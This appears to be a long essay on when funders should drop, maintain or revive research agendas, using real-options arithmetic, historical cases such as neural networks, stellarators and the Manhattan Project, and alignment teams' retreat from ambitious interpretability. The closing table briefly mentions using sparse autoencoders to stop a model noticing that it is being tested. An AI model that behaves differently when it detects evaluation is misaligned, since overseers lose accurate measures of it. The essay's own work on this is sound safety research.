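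When both suspension and permanent closure are possible, it may be best to delay choosing between them. Guerra, Kort and colleagues (2018), in *Hysteresis due to irreversible exit*, found that a firm may do best to keep operating for now if its price is just above the threshold for closing. If the price falls further, the firm should close for good, but if the price rises a little, it should suspend operations. *An Investment Model with Switching Costs and the Option to Abandon* (2016) describes a similar range in which the owner should do nothing until the price rises or falls. The rise makes suspension attractive because it makes a later return more likely. Likewise, if an agenda is in serious trouble, a modestly encouraging result could be a reason to keep a skeleton team but not everyone.

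### A rule for a skeleton team

Suppose a skeleton team costs m a year, and that each year there is a chance h that the funder will want the agenda back at full size. If the funder has closed the agenda completely, restarting it will cost R, and the delay will cost a further D in late results. On average the funder waits 1/h years before wanting the agenda back, so the upkeep comes to m/h. The team is worth keeping if this is less than the R + D it saves, or

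m < h × (R + D).

Suppose m = 1, R = 6 and D = 4, all in team-years. R is about what the earlier rebuilding formula gives for four teams of five people after three years away. D is roughly the value lost when results worth 20 team-years arrive two years late, if they lose 10% of their value each year. If h is 15%, the skeleton team saves an average of 1.5 team-years for each one it uses, so the funder should keep it. If h is 5%, it saves only 0.5, and the funder should close it.

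Keeping the agenda alive breaks even when the chance of wanting it back is 10% a year, or 65% over the next ten years. A funder can therefore reasonably close an agenda when that chance is 5% a year, even though it then has a 40% chance of wanting the agenda back within ten years.

The rule assumes that a skeleton team eliminates the entire restart cost and delay. If it saves only 60% of them, because the funder must still hire and train most of the people, the break-even point rises from 10% to about 17%, and even an agenda with an h of 15% isn't worth the upkeep. Discounting alone raises the break-even point only to 11%, if the funder pays for upkeep at the start of each year and values next year's savings 10% less.

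It also assumes that the need is equally likely to arise in any year, which isn't true in the running example. Suppose the funder will turn to B only if A produces nothing in six years, which has a 56% chance of happening.

| Plan for B | Average cost in team-years |
|---|---|
| Keep a skeleton team until B is needed or A succeeds | 4.6 |
| Close B and restart it after six dry years on A | 5.6 |
| Close B and start rebuilding after four dry years on A | at most 3.9 |

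The last plan is cheapest because the funder can predict the date and avoid the delay. A skeleton team is most useful when the weaker agenda could be needed suddenly, for instance if the favoured one works on one generation of models and fails on the next.

The rule also treats R as fixed, although rebuilding costs more the longer a team has been gone.

So far the skeleton team has produced nothing except readiness. If its research is worth v a year, the true cost of upkeep is only m − v, and the rule becomes

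m − v < h × (R + D).

With h at 5%, the team is worth keeping if its research is more than half as valuable as what the same money would produce elsewhere. A small team may easily meet that threshold, because the first team-year on a second, independent agenda can add more than the tenth on the favourite, as in the running example. The team can then be worth funding for its research alone, even if the funder never expands it. But if an agenda needs a minimum number of people to produce anything, v is close to zero for a smaller team, and only the value of readiness remains.

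### Cheaper forms of upkeep

A funder can keep an agenda recoverable without supporting a whole team. The invented figures below show how a funder could compare the alternatives. As before, they are in team-years, and a full restart counts as 10, including its delay.

| Form of upkeep | Yearly cost | Saving on return | Worthwhile if h exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived code, data and notes on failed experiments | 0.02 | 0.5 | 4% |
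| Yearly review by two former members | 0.05 | 1 | 5% |
| A few students with a part-time supervisor | 0.3 | 4 | 7.5% |
| Skeleton team | 1 | 10 | 10% |

The last column compares each form with doing nothing, which is misleading if the funder could choose a cheaper form. Replacing the students with a skeleton team costs 0.7 more a year and saves 6 more, so it makes sense only if h is above about 12%. If h is between 7.5% and 12%, the students are the better choice.

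An archive preserves little of an agenda, because it captures hardly any tacit knowledge and its code soon becomes obsolete. But it costs so little that a funder should nearly always pay for one, preferably before the team leaves, while somebody can still explain which results were mistakes. Training students preserves more, because they learn from people who did the work. But if there are no jobs in the agenda, students take on part of the funder's risk, and the good ones will probably move to something else.

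A review is mainly useful for detecting when the agenda has become worth reviving, and it preserves hardly any skill. Without a review, the funder may pay for upkeep for years and still miss the chance to revive the agenda, which was the reason for the upkeep.

### Will anyone ever close an agenda?

All these calculations assume that the funder will stop when it should. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, doubt that organisations reliably do so. Unlike a financial option, a research project usually has no expiry date and no market price beyond its owner's influence, and its staff can keep changing what counts as success.

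This difficulty has been called the "impossibility of proving failure". A team that misses a target has shown only that it could not reach it with that much time and money. It can ask for more, try another method, or find another use for what it has learned. In alignment, a team that fails to explain a whole neural network might propose to explain one important part, and nobody could prove that goal hopeless either.

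Executives and project managers also have different interests. An executive with twenty projects is "holding the option" on each, while the manager of a single project is "being the option" and may lose a career if it closes. Managers at one technology firm told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that kept going after the firm had formally decided to end them.

In Pindyck's first example, the project is worth $0.40 if its owner stops when the second phase proves necessary, and loses $0.20 if the owner always continues. If the owner fails to stop with probability q, the project is worth 0.40 − 0.60q, so starting it makes sense only if the owner has more than a one-in-three chance of stopping.

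Adner and Levinthal suggest fixed milestones, strict deadlines and a narrow mandate for each project. They concede that a firm that closes every project on schedule will waste promising discoveries that fall outside the original plan. They think options reasoning suits a well-defined investment, such as a foreign factory, better than open-ended research.

McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow (2004), in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, replied that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility, since a firm can also shrink a project or change its direction. A firm that rigidly follows stopping criteria written at the start ignores what it has learned since. They consider a project more valuable as an option when it is free to change course, and they blame a firm's failure to end bad projects on its management rather than on real options theory.

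They also list ways to make stopping easier, drawn from research on how organisations retreat from failing projects. A firm can change a project's leadership, announce a spending limit, offer its staff other work, make failure less damaging to careers, or separate the people who start projects from those who evaluate them. In one of their examples, a company team planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth. After advice from McGrath, it began instead with small markets where customers would pay for the technology as it was. The company later closed the venture and moved the work into an existing business, which was easier because it had spent less.

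McGrath and colleagues have the better argument about what counts as a "real option", since changing direction clearly can be valuable. But a funder deciding whether to start an agenda needs to know if it will really stop funding that agenda, and their reply doesn't resolve Adner and Levinthal's doubt about this. The same doubt applies to skeleton teams. Their members know the agenda best and have the most to gain from saying that it is about to be needed, so somebody else should estimate h.

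A funder can let teams change their goals but still assess each change. When a team misses its target and proposes a new one, the funder can treat the proposal as a new application and compare it with what others would do with the same money. This comparison would include switching costs but not sunk costs.

### Review dates and stopping criteria

The US Department of Energy's Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds energy research that is too risky for most other funders, works partly in this way. Most public funders award a grant and then interfere very little. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes how ARPA-E staff can abandon a project, raise or cut its budget, and lengthen or shorten its timetable, and it treats these powers as real options.

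ARPA-E also defines progress in advance. According to the think tank ITIF, each program must explain how its success would change the energy system, identify the main barriers, and provide milestones and ways to measure progress. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* reports that a manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress.

A funder that can stop projects should be able to take larger risks at the start, and ARPA-E does appear to take them. In a separate study of the agency's project selection, Goldstein and Kearney found that its program directors tend to fund proposals on which expert reviewers disagree more, and that this did not significantly reduce the projects' short-term performance. This is encouraging for funders of disputed alignment agendas, but it is weak evidence for stopping rules. ARPA-E's directors also design the programs, choose the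 projects and work closely with the researchers, and any of these could explain the result. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) describes active management and the directors' independence as important, but cautions that they do not guarantee success and that a program without them would not necessarily fail.

Alignment may be a reasonable place to copy the approach. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the ARPA model suits research with a practical mission on early-stage technologies. The harder problem is finding a milestone that indicates whether an agenda is sound. Papers and new staff are easy to count, but an unsound agenda can have plenty of both.

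Suppose a funder could find a test that a sound agenda would pass within a year 80% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time. An example might be predicting a model's unwanted behaviour from its internals before anyone has observed it. If A starts with a 60% chance of being sound and fails the test, its chance becomes

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 30%.

That is below the 32% at which a team facing a year of preparation should move to B. Without such a test, the team would need six years without a breakthrough to reach the same conclusion. A good milestone can therefore save far more than a strict deadline, which forces a decision without providing new evidence.

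Even this test would fail one sound agenda in five. The funder could reduce the damage by agreeing beforehand to suspend an agenda that fails, and to close it permanently only if a later review finds that h has fallen too low to justify the upkeep. The funder should also set the test and the review date before the results arrive, and let the team argue for a different test only until then.

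## What happened to research programs that were dropped and later revived?

Whether it is worth paying to keep an agenda alive depends on how often funders later want to revive one they closed. Alignment teams gave up their first large agendas too recently for anyone to count how many return, but older sciences have longer histories. In the four cases below, funders or laboratory directors turned away from a line of work or gave it low priority, while somebody else or a small group continued it. The wait for a revival ranged from about two years to more than four decades.

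### Neural networks

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Researchers train it by showing it examples and adjusting the weights whenever the output is wrong, rather than by writing rules for it. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, built the best-known early network, the Mark I Perceptron, in the late 1950s with money from the US military. It had a 400-pixel camera and a layer of 512 adjustable weights that drove eight outputs, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*.

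By the mid-1960s the favourite was symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules and the computer reasons with them. Two of its supporters, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Perceptrons* in 1969. The book was a mathematical study of networks with a single layer of adjustable weights, and it proved that there are simple things they cannot do. The easiest example is a task called exclusive-or, in which a unit must respond when exactly one of two inputs is on. The unit responds if

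w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ,

where each x is 1 if that input is on and 0 if it is off, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and θ is a threshold. To respond to either input alone, the unit needs w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. To stay silent when both are off, it needs θ ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the unit also responds when both inputs are on. No choice of weights avoids this.

Researchers already knew in the 1960s that a second layer of weights could overcome the limits of a single-layer perceptron, but they had no good way to train it. When a two-layer network gave a wrong output, any of the earlier weights could be at fault, and nobody knew how to work out how much each one had contributed to the error. Minsky and Papert's proof covered only a single layer. They offered an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to more layers would be "sterile", and added that finding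 out whether they were right was an important problem. The conclusion that mattered for funding was about networks with any number of layers, so it rested on this judgement rather than on the proof.

Many accounts hold that Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* killed neural network research. Minsky encouraged this view, telling an interviewer in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". Papert was more ironic, retelling the story in *One AI or Many?* (The Daily Papert) as a fairy tale about two sister sciences.

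In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that Minsky and Papert's proofs left much more room for argument than people came to believe. He attributes the belief that they had ruled out further progress on neural networks to the rise of symbolic AI, which was establishing itself as the legitimate way to do AI, with its own authorities and control of resources.

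The dates in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), an earlier thesis on the same controversy, support this. Of the three main American groups, Bernard Widrow's had moved to antennas and telephone systems a few years before the book came out. The group at the research institute SRI stopped when its funding ran out in 1966, and turned to robotics. Only Rosenblatt was still building perceptrons, and he was already short of money. His main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, made grants of around $40,000 to $50,000. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could pay hundreds of thousands or millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI. American science budgets grew much more slowly from about 1965, and the military began to ask for practical results. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

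Olazaran's thesis is too ready to treat the missing training method as a matter of rhetoric, because he belongs to a school of sociology that refuses, on principle, to explain the outcome of a scientific dispute by one side's being technically better. The missing method was a real obstacle that neural network researchers had been struggling with long before 1969. But his chronology doesn't depend on his sociology. Minsky and Papert's book came too late to have started the decline, although it probably prolonged it. Minsky later said that he and Papert had solved all the easy problems and left students nothing to do. By the 1980s, Communications of the ACM reports, AI textbooks had stopped discussing neural networks.

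Most of the people who kept neural network research going were not trying to build AI. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan, Stephen Grossberg in the United States and a few others continued through the 1970s, many of them studying memory or the brain. The research held up better in Europe than in America. A 1973 report on British AI by the mathematician James Lighthill gave brain modelling as much attention as symbolic AI. Engineering schools also had a tradition of research on pattern recognition, which had never depended on AI departments. By paying for neuroscience, psychology or engineering, funders preserved neural networks as an option for AI at no extra cost, though few of them can have thought of it that way.

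Neural network research first revived after 17 years, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* in 1986 showing that back-propagation could train networks with several layers. The method measures the error in the output, then works backwards layer by layer, using calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would reduce that error. Paul Werbos had described the idea in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but hardly anyone took it up then, perhaps because so few people were still working on such networks.

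Interest soon faded again. Bell Labs had neural networks reading bank cheques by 1996, but the approach remained marginal until the 2010s. During this period, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit that brings together scientists from different universities, became an important supporter. It had made Hinton a fellow in 1987, which he told CIFAR was partly why he had moved to Canada. In 2004 a group of about 15 computer scientists, biologists and engineers asked CIFAR to back a program on neural computation, which Hinton then led for ten years. The CIFAR official who recommended the program was a physician. Most computer scientists thought the idea was hopeless, and one in the same job might well have turned it down.

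The program received about $10 million over ten years, or roughly $1 million a year, which is less than the cost assumed earlier for a single team of five. It could do a lot with this money because members such as Hinton and Yann LeCun already had university posts. The program gave them contact with one another. Hinton told the University of Toronto that small unofficial meetings before an annual conference, where members discussed unpublished ideas, had been very important. The program also trained newcomers. Sandusky (2024) reports in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* that its first summer school in 2005 had 28 participants, and that the school had more than 2,700 alumni by 2024.

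Sandusky was writing for CIFAR, which has good reason to celebrate its part in the revival. Nobody can say how much later the revival would have come without CIFAR's program. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland was also developing new kinds of neural network, and computing power would have become cheap regardless of what CIFAR did.

In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a neural network in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Allowed five guesses per picture, it failed on about 15% of the pictures, against 26% for the runner-up. They had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. A few months later Google paid $44 million for the company the three had just founded, which had no products. The return in 1986 had cost very little because a handful of academics already had the skills. By 2013 every large technology company wanted those skills at once, which drove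 up the price of acquiring them.

### Were the funders of 1969 wrong?

Rosenblatt had wanted a much larger machine. Marshall Yovits, who had handled his grants at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that building one would have been pointless because the hardware of the time was inadequate. Yovits had two decades of hindsight and a decision to defend, but he was probably right. Even in 1987, when the field had recovered, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski estimated that a real-time simulation of the brain would need about 100,000 times the power of the largest general-purpose computer. He expected a machine that powerful to cost $3 million by about 2015. Practical networks turned out to need far less power than a whole-brain simulation, but they still weren't possible until computers improved, and more money for perceptrons in 1969 would not have changed that.

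The training problem, by contrast, needed a few mathematically minded people and modest computing, which grants of the size the Office of Naval Research normally made could have paid for. Minsky and Papert had themselves called the question important. In Pindyck's terms for investments, the cost of computing was an outside uncertainty that a funder could wait out, while how to train several layers was a technical uncertainty that only research could settle. Funders were sensible to refuse the big machine, but they could have recognised at the time that leaving the training problem to people in other fields was a mistake.

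Marvin Denicoff, another official at the Office of Naval Research, would have objected that funders hear this argument constantly. In Denicoff's experience, a program makes 80 or 90% of the progress it will ever make within a few years, and afterwards somebody always needs one more year and one more million dollars. This was badly wrong about neural networks, since nearly all the progress was still to come, but it may still have been a decent rule for a funder facing dozens of such requests.

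Symbolic AI disappointed its backers. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999. The mainstream of the field then took up statistical methods before neural networks, so the abandoned neural network agenda had not been the only alternative to symbolic AI.

### Stellarators

Fusion researchers try to hold a plasma, a very hot gas of charged particles, inside a magnetic field that is usually shaped like a doughnut. The field lines must twist as they go round, or the particles drift out. In a stellarator, which the Princeton astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer invented in 1951, coils outside the plasma produce the whole twist. In a tokamak, a Soviet design, an electric current through the plasma produces much of it. The tokamak needs simpler coils, but its current is hard to sustain for long and can collapse suddenly.

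During the 1960s Princeton's largest stellarator, the Model C, lost its plasma much faster than its builders had hoped. At a conference in Novosibirsk in August 1968, Soviet physicists reported that their T-3 tokamak had reached around 10 million degrees and held its heat far better than the stellarators. Western physicists were doubtful, so in 1969 a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed the Soviet temperature measurements. Princeton shut down the Model C and rebuilt it as a tokamak, which was running in 1970.

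Evidence about rival agendas is rarely this good. The difference was large, both sides cared about the quantity the British measured, and the British had no stake in the tokamak. Princeton also lost unusually little by switching. It could reuse the building, the power supplies and parts of the machine, and its plasma physicists could stay in their field.

Researchers in Germany and Japan kept working on stellarators. In the 1960s, the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics near Munich ran small stellarators with much cooler plasmas, and these leaked far less than Princeton's. That suggested the problem might be with the Model C rather than with stellarators in general. The institute built a series of larger machines, all called Wendelstein, in the 1970s and 1980s. In Japan, physicists at Kyoto University developed a related design, the heliotron, which led to the Large Helical Device in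 1998.

Stellarators had always lost particles too easily because of the shape of their magnetic fields. In the 1980s theorists found shapes that hold particles much better, and computers had become fast enough to design the coils. Wendelstein 7-X, which started up in Greifswald in December 2015, has 50 large twisted coils whose shapes nobody could have worked out in 1969. The site cost about €1 billion between 1997 and 2014, including staff, and the machine was years late.

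Wendelstein 7-X has performed well. In 2021 physicists showed that its improved shape had reduced the heat losses it was meant to reduce. In May 2025 the machine set a record by sustaining its triple product for 43 seconds, longer than any tokamak had managed at that level. The triple product is the plasma's density multiplied by its temperature and by how long the plasma holds its energy. Tokamaks had reached higher values, but only for a few seconds.

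Princeton began its own return to stellarators in the 2000s, when it started building the National Compact Stellarator Experiment. The US Department of Energy cancelled the project in 2008, after the estimated cost had risen from $102 million to about $170 million and completion had slipped by four years. Princeton still had excellent fusion physicists, but it had not built a large stellarator for four decades, and this one required extremely precise parts. The loss of experience may have contributed to the problems. However, the German machine was also late and over budget, even though the Germans had never stopped working on stellarators, so much of the difficulty must come from stellarators themselves.

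Princeton was right to convert its Model C stellarator into a tokamak. Tokamaks gave the best results in fusion for decades afterwards, and a laboratory with one big machine could hardly run both designs. It would have been a mistake for every laboratory to drop stellarators, but Princeton's directors could see that others were still working on them. Neither design has produced a power station yet, so it is still unclear which is the better route to one.

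### The Manhattan Project

The wartime program to build the atomic bomb, cited earlier as an example of parallel work, pursued several competing methods of enriching uranium. Some of its low-priority work also suddenly became essential. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) uses the historical record to examine how the program's leaders managed the competing approaches after starting them.

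Until the middle of 1944, the Los Alamos laboratory worked on competing weapon designs at the same time. Most of the effort went into the design that engineers understood best. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, also assigned a small group to a much less familiar design, called implosion, as a second priority, and a still smaller group to an idea that nobody expected to be ready during the war. In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor, and by July further measurements had shown that the preferred design would never work with it. The whole plutonium program, which had its own factories, now depended on the implosion group.

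Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in two weeks and put most of its resources into implosion. A test succeeded almost exactly a year later. The implosion group had been small, but it had already made important findings that the staff who joined it could build on. These staff also worked for the same director on the same site, and could change jobs without resigning, moving house or applying for a grant. An alignment funder that wanted to expand a neglected agenda would rarely have these advantages.

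Because the measurements were new and could have been misleading, Oppenheimer proposed stopping the failed work at once but keeping the option to resume it. No essential people or installations would leave for the next month, so the laboratory could return to the old design at any time in that period without losing more than a month. This precaution required little and protected the project in case the measurements were wrong.

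Uranium enrichment was also in crisis in 1944, when neither of the two main methods was meeting its targets. Project leaders had rejected a third method, thermal diffusion, at the start, but the US Navy had kept supporting the physicist Philip Abelson, who was developing it for the Navy's own purposes. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using thermal diffusion to enrich the uranium slightly before sending it to the other plants. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant. By the following spring, the three methods were being used as successive stages of a single process.

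Lenfle concludes that Nelson and the economists who followed him drew too narrow a lesson, because they imagined a manager who starts several approaches and later picks the winner. Groves and Oppenheimer also moved people between approaches, combined competing approaches, and added one they had rejected earlier. Combining enrichment methods worked because they all produced the same material, at different grades. Research agendas usually don't combine so easily, although work on reading a model's internals might provide evidence for work on supervising its behaviour.

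Lenfle says little about the bill, but the project's accounts are public. This is what the main parts had cost by the end of 1945:

| Part of the project | Cost |
|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant | $512M |
| Electromagnetic plant | $478M |
| Thermal diffusion plant | $16M |
| Plutonium production at Hanford | $390M |
| Los Alamos laboratory | $74M |
| Whole project, including other sites | $1,890M |

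Parallel work was much more expensive once it required factories than while it was still research. The two largest enrichment plants each cost about five times the $100 million expected in 1942, and the government shut down nearly all of the electromagnetic one within a year and a half of the war's end. Continuing work on a second weapon design cost far less. The entire Los Alamos laboratory accounted for 4% of the project's total cost, and the implosion group was only a small part of the laboratory before the crisis.

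The wartime budget is a limitation of the case for anyone with a fixed budget, who has to shrink one approach to add another. Groves could say that time mattered more than money because he had nearly unlimited money. Lenfle doesn't regard the budget as a limitation, arguing that it simply gave the managers more strategies to choose from. But Lenfle accepts that urgency drove the whole policy, and that with more time the leaders would probably have done more basic research before building anything.

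### The centrifuge, dropped twice

The project dropped the centrifuge in November 1942, but it outlasted all the other enrichment methods. After the war, the Soviet Union set captured German and Austrian scientists to work on it, and Soviet engineers had it in industrial use by the early 1960s. One of the Austrians, Gernot Zippe, was allowed to leave in 1956 and soon repeated some of the work at the University of Virginia, where the American wartime research had begun. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop the technology together. The centrifuge eventually replaced gaseous diffusion everywhere because it uses a small fraction of the electricity, and the last American diffusion plant closed in 2013.

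Groves and his advisers were nevertheless right to drop the centrifuge, because they needed results within about three years and it took more than a decade of further development. A deadline can justify dropping the agenda that would be best in the long run.

The United States dropped centrifuges again in 1985, when the Department of Energy cancelled a large plant in Ohio, on which it had spent billions of dollars, because a new laser method looked more promising. The department had less excuse this time, because no war imposed a deadline and it was giving up a working technology for one that had not yet worked on an industrial scale. The company that took over the government's enrichment business abandoned the laser method in 1999 and went back to centrifuges, but it went bankrupt in 2014 without having finished a commercial centrifuge plant. By then European and Russian firms had been running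 centrifuges for decades.

### The programs that stayed dead

These cases are all well known because the programs came back. People rarely write histories of methods that were dropped and never needed again. A funder who learns only from revivals will overestimate how often they happen, and probably also how much the few researchers who kept working on a dropped program helped.

Suppose that funders dropped 100 programs, small groups kept 40 of them going, and three of those 40 were revived within 30 years. A historian who studied only the three revivals would find a group behind each one, but would miss the 37 programs that groups kept going without a revival, and so could overestimate how much such groups help. A program with a group had a 7.5% chance of revival over the whole period, or about 0.26% a year. If only ten programs had kept a group, with the same three revivals, the chance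 would have been 30%, or 1.2% a year. Both annual rates are far below the 10% at which the skeleton team in the earlier example broke even.

The three revivals look the same in both versions. A funder needs to know how many groups carried on without success, and the case histories don't include that number. They do suggest why the groups were often worth funding anyway. The neuroscientists and the Navy's physicist were producing something their sponsors wanted in the meantime, so their funding could be justified without counting on a revival.

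Scientific papers offer a way to count the failures as well as the successes, because databases also list the papers that nobody rediscovered. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, examined 22.4 million papers from the natural and social sciences, some of them more than a century old. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that gets little attention for years and then a great deal. Earlier studies had used arbitrary cut-offs to identify them, such as a minimum number of years asleep. Ke and colleagues instead gave every paper a score,

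B = Σ (ℓ(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t)),

summed over the years from publication to the year in which the paper received the most citations. Here c(t) is the number of citations in year t, and ℓ(t) is the number the paper would have received if its citations had risen in a straight line from the first year to the peak. A paper whose citations do rise in a straight line scores 0. One that nobody cites until year 10, when it gets 20 citations, scores 90. If it has to wait until year 20 for the same 20 citations, it scores 190.

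Ke and colleagues scored papers by how delayed their recognition was. The scores ran continuously from low to very high, with no gap between ordinary papers and "sleeping beauties", which go largely unnoticed for years before being widely cited. They conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Many of the highest-scoring papers went largely unnoticed for more than 50 years. A 1958 paper on a method for making graphite oxide began to be cited heavily in 2007, after physicists became interested in graphene, a related material.

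"Not exceptional" means only that no clear line separates the sleepers from other papers. Strong cases are still rare. The top 1,000 are about one in 22,000 of the papers studied, and the bar isn't very high, since a paper with no citations before year 20 and 34 in that year would qualify. The study also leaves out papers without any citations, which make up 12.8 million of the 35.2 million in the database. Some of those were too new to have been cited, but many of the others will presumably never be cited.

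Another difficulty in applying these results to research programs is that a paper can go largely uncited while its idea is widely used. The statistician Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data is among the top 15, with an awakening in 2002. But the technique it introduced, now called principal component analysis, was in wide use for most of the twentieth century, and later users learned it from other sources and didn't cite Pearson. A paper also remains usable without paid staff, and a chemist can follow a recipe from 1958 without having met anyone who used it then. An agenda that depends on unwritten know-how would be harder to revive.

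For about 80% of the top 1,000 papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Neural networks and stellarators partly fit this pattern, since both had to wait for better computers, which their own researchers did not build. A funder deciding whether to reopen an agenda should therefore look at what has changed outside it, because the people inside may have been making the same case, correctly or not, for 20 years.

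The chance of revival also seems to shrink with time. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), a follow-up to the study that named sleeping beauties, Anthony van Raan recalls that a paper's chance of waking fell rapidly with the length of a deep sleep. The length of the sleep mattered less for papers that had kept a few readers. A little attention may help keep an idea alive, or those papers may just have been better. A funder should not assume that an agenda ignored for 15 years is as likely to be revived next year as one that closed recently.

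### Kept alive without result

In 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a jar of water with metal electrodes. Other laboratories failed to repeat the result, and within months most physicists had dismissed it. A small community kept working on cold fusion for decades, with its own conferences and occasional funding from companies and governments. In 2015 Google decided to have the most promising experiments repeated, and it paid about 30 researchers who had made no earlier claims for cold fusion to do so. They reported in 2019 that they had found no evidence of the effect, though they had developed some useful instruments and learned more about metals that absorb hydrogen.

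Google spent about $10 million on cold fusion, the same as CIFAR's first ten years of support for neural computation. Most experts considered both ideas hopeless, but neural networks were already reading cheques when CIFAR made its grant, whereas cold fusion had never produced an experiment that other people could reliably repeat. Like neural networks, the German stellarators of the 1960s and the implosion group before the 1944 crisis had encouraging results. Perhaps a funder should ask whether a declining agenda has achieved anything that the case against it fails to explain.

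Asking that question would have saved money on cold fusion, but not on Cyc. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing it down as millions of facts and rules. Cyc belonged to symbolic AI, the tradition that had displaced neural networks, and it had produced results, including specialised applications with paying customers. Lenat kept it going through the collapse of symbolic AI until his death in 2023. By one estimate, it had by then taken about $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, or 400 team-years for teams of five. It never acquired general common sense, while language models, which are neural networks, learned a great deal of it from ordinary text. In the last months of his life, Lenat argued with the psychologist Gary Marcus that Cyc could make those models more trustworthy. It might still do so, so nobody can say for certain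 that the work was wasted.

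## What happened when alignment teams gave up a leading agenda?

Several prominent alignment teams have turned away from the work they were best known for, though no alignment agenda is old enough to have spent decades out of favour. The largest retreat is from ambitious interpretability, the attempt to understand fully how a neural network computes what it does. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up this aim, and Anthropic's team announced a similar shift a year later. Neither company closed its team. Two shorter cases, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and OpenAI, were much more disruptive.

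### What the ambitious agenda promised

For decades most people assumed that nobody could ever say what a neural network was doing inside. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, recalls that Chris Olah, who later co-founded the company with others, was among the first to try to understand all of a network's pieces systematically. A 2021 Anthropic paper, quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), compared the task to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. Anthropic hoped this would explain current safety problems and perhaps reveal those of future models before anyone built them. The field grew from a handful of people to hundreds in about five years.

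The first obstacle was that single neurons seemed hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes how networks often appear to represent many unrelated concepts in one neuron, which researchers call polysemanticity. For example, one neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping patterns, each spread across many neurons.

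A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate those patterns. If x is the list of numbers passing through the model at some point, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Df + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f has many more entries, called features, than x, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from them. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make

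‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

as small as possible. The first term is the rebuilding error. The second penalises active features, so that only a few are active at once. Researchers then read the passages that activate each feature and try to name it.

Suppose a model has two neurons and three concepts: dogs, cars and tax law. It can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

dogs (1, 0), cars (−0.5, 0.87), tax law (−0.5, −0.87).

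The first neuron changes whenever any of the three concepts comes up, so looking at it alone doesn't help. An autoencoder with three features can measure how far the activity points in each concept's direction. For a text about cars, it gets 1 for cars and negative numbers for the others, which it correctly sets to 0. But a text about both dogs and cars produces the activity (0.5, 0.87), and this simple autoencoder finds each concept at only half its true strength. The method depends on concepts rarely occurring together, and some error remains even when it mostly works.

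In real models, autoencoders' reconstruction errors were large. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's activity at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a whole computation would require autoencoders at several layers at once, and their errors could add up. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Leo Gao of OpenAI, who later took opposite sides over the agenda, broadly agreed in their replies. Nanda thought the drop in performance was hard to convert precisely into computing power, and guessed that autoencoders might be useful anyway.

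Another problem was that a readable explanation could be wrong. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They recommend statistically testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

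### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year, it mainly tried to reduce the reconstruction error while keeping few features active, and the numbers improved. But according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team learned little about whether autoencoders could give a readable account of a model, because nobody knew how small the error had to be. It learned much more after it began testing them on practical tasks.

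| Task | How sparse autoencoders did |
|---|---|
| Classifying text that differs from the training examples | By and large no more robust than simpler classifiers |
| Spotting personal information | Better in one study, except on data in English only |
| Making a model forget something | Poorly |
| Stopping a model from noticing that it is being tested | No better than a very simple method |
| Discovering that a model tracks which people and things it knows facts about | Usefully |
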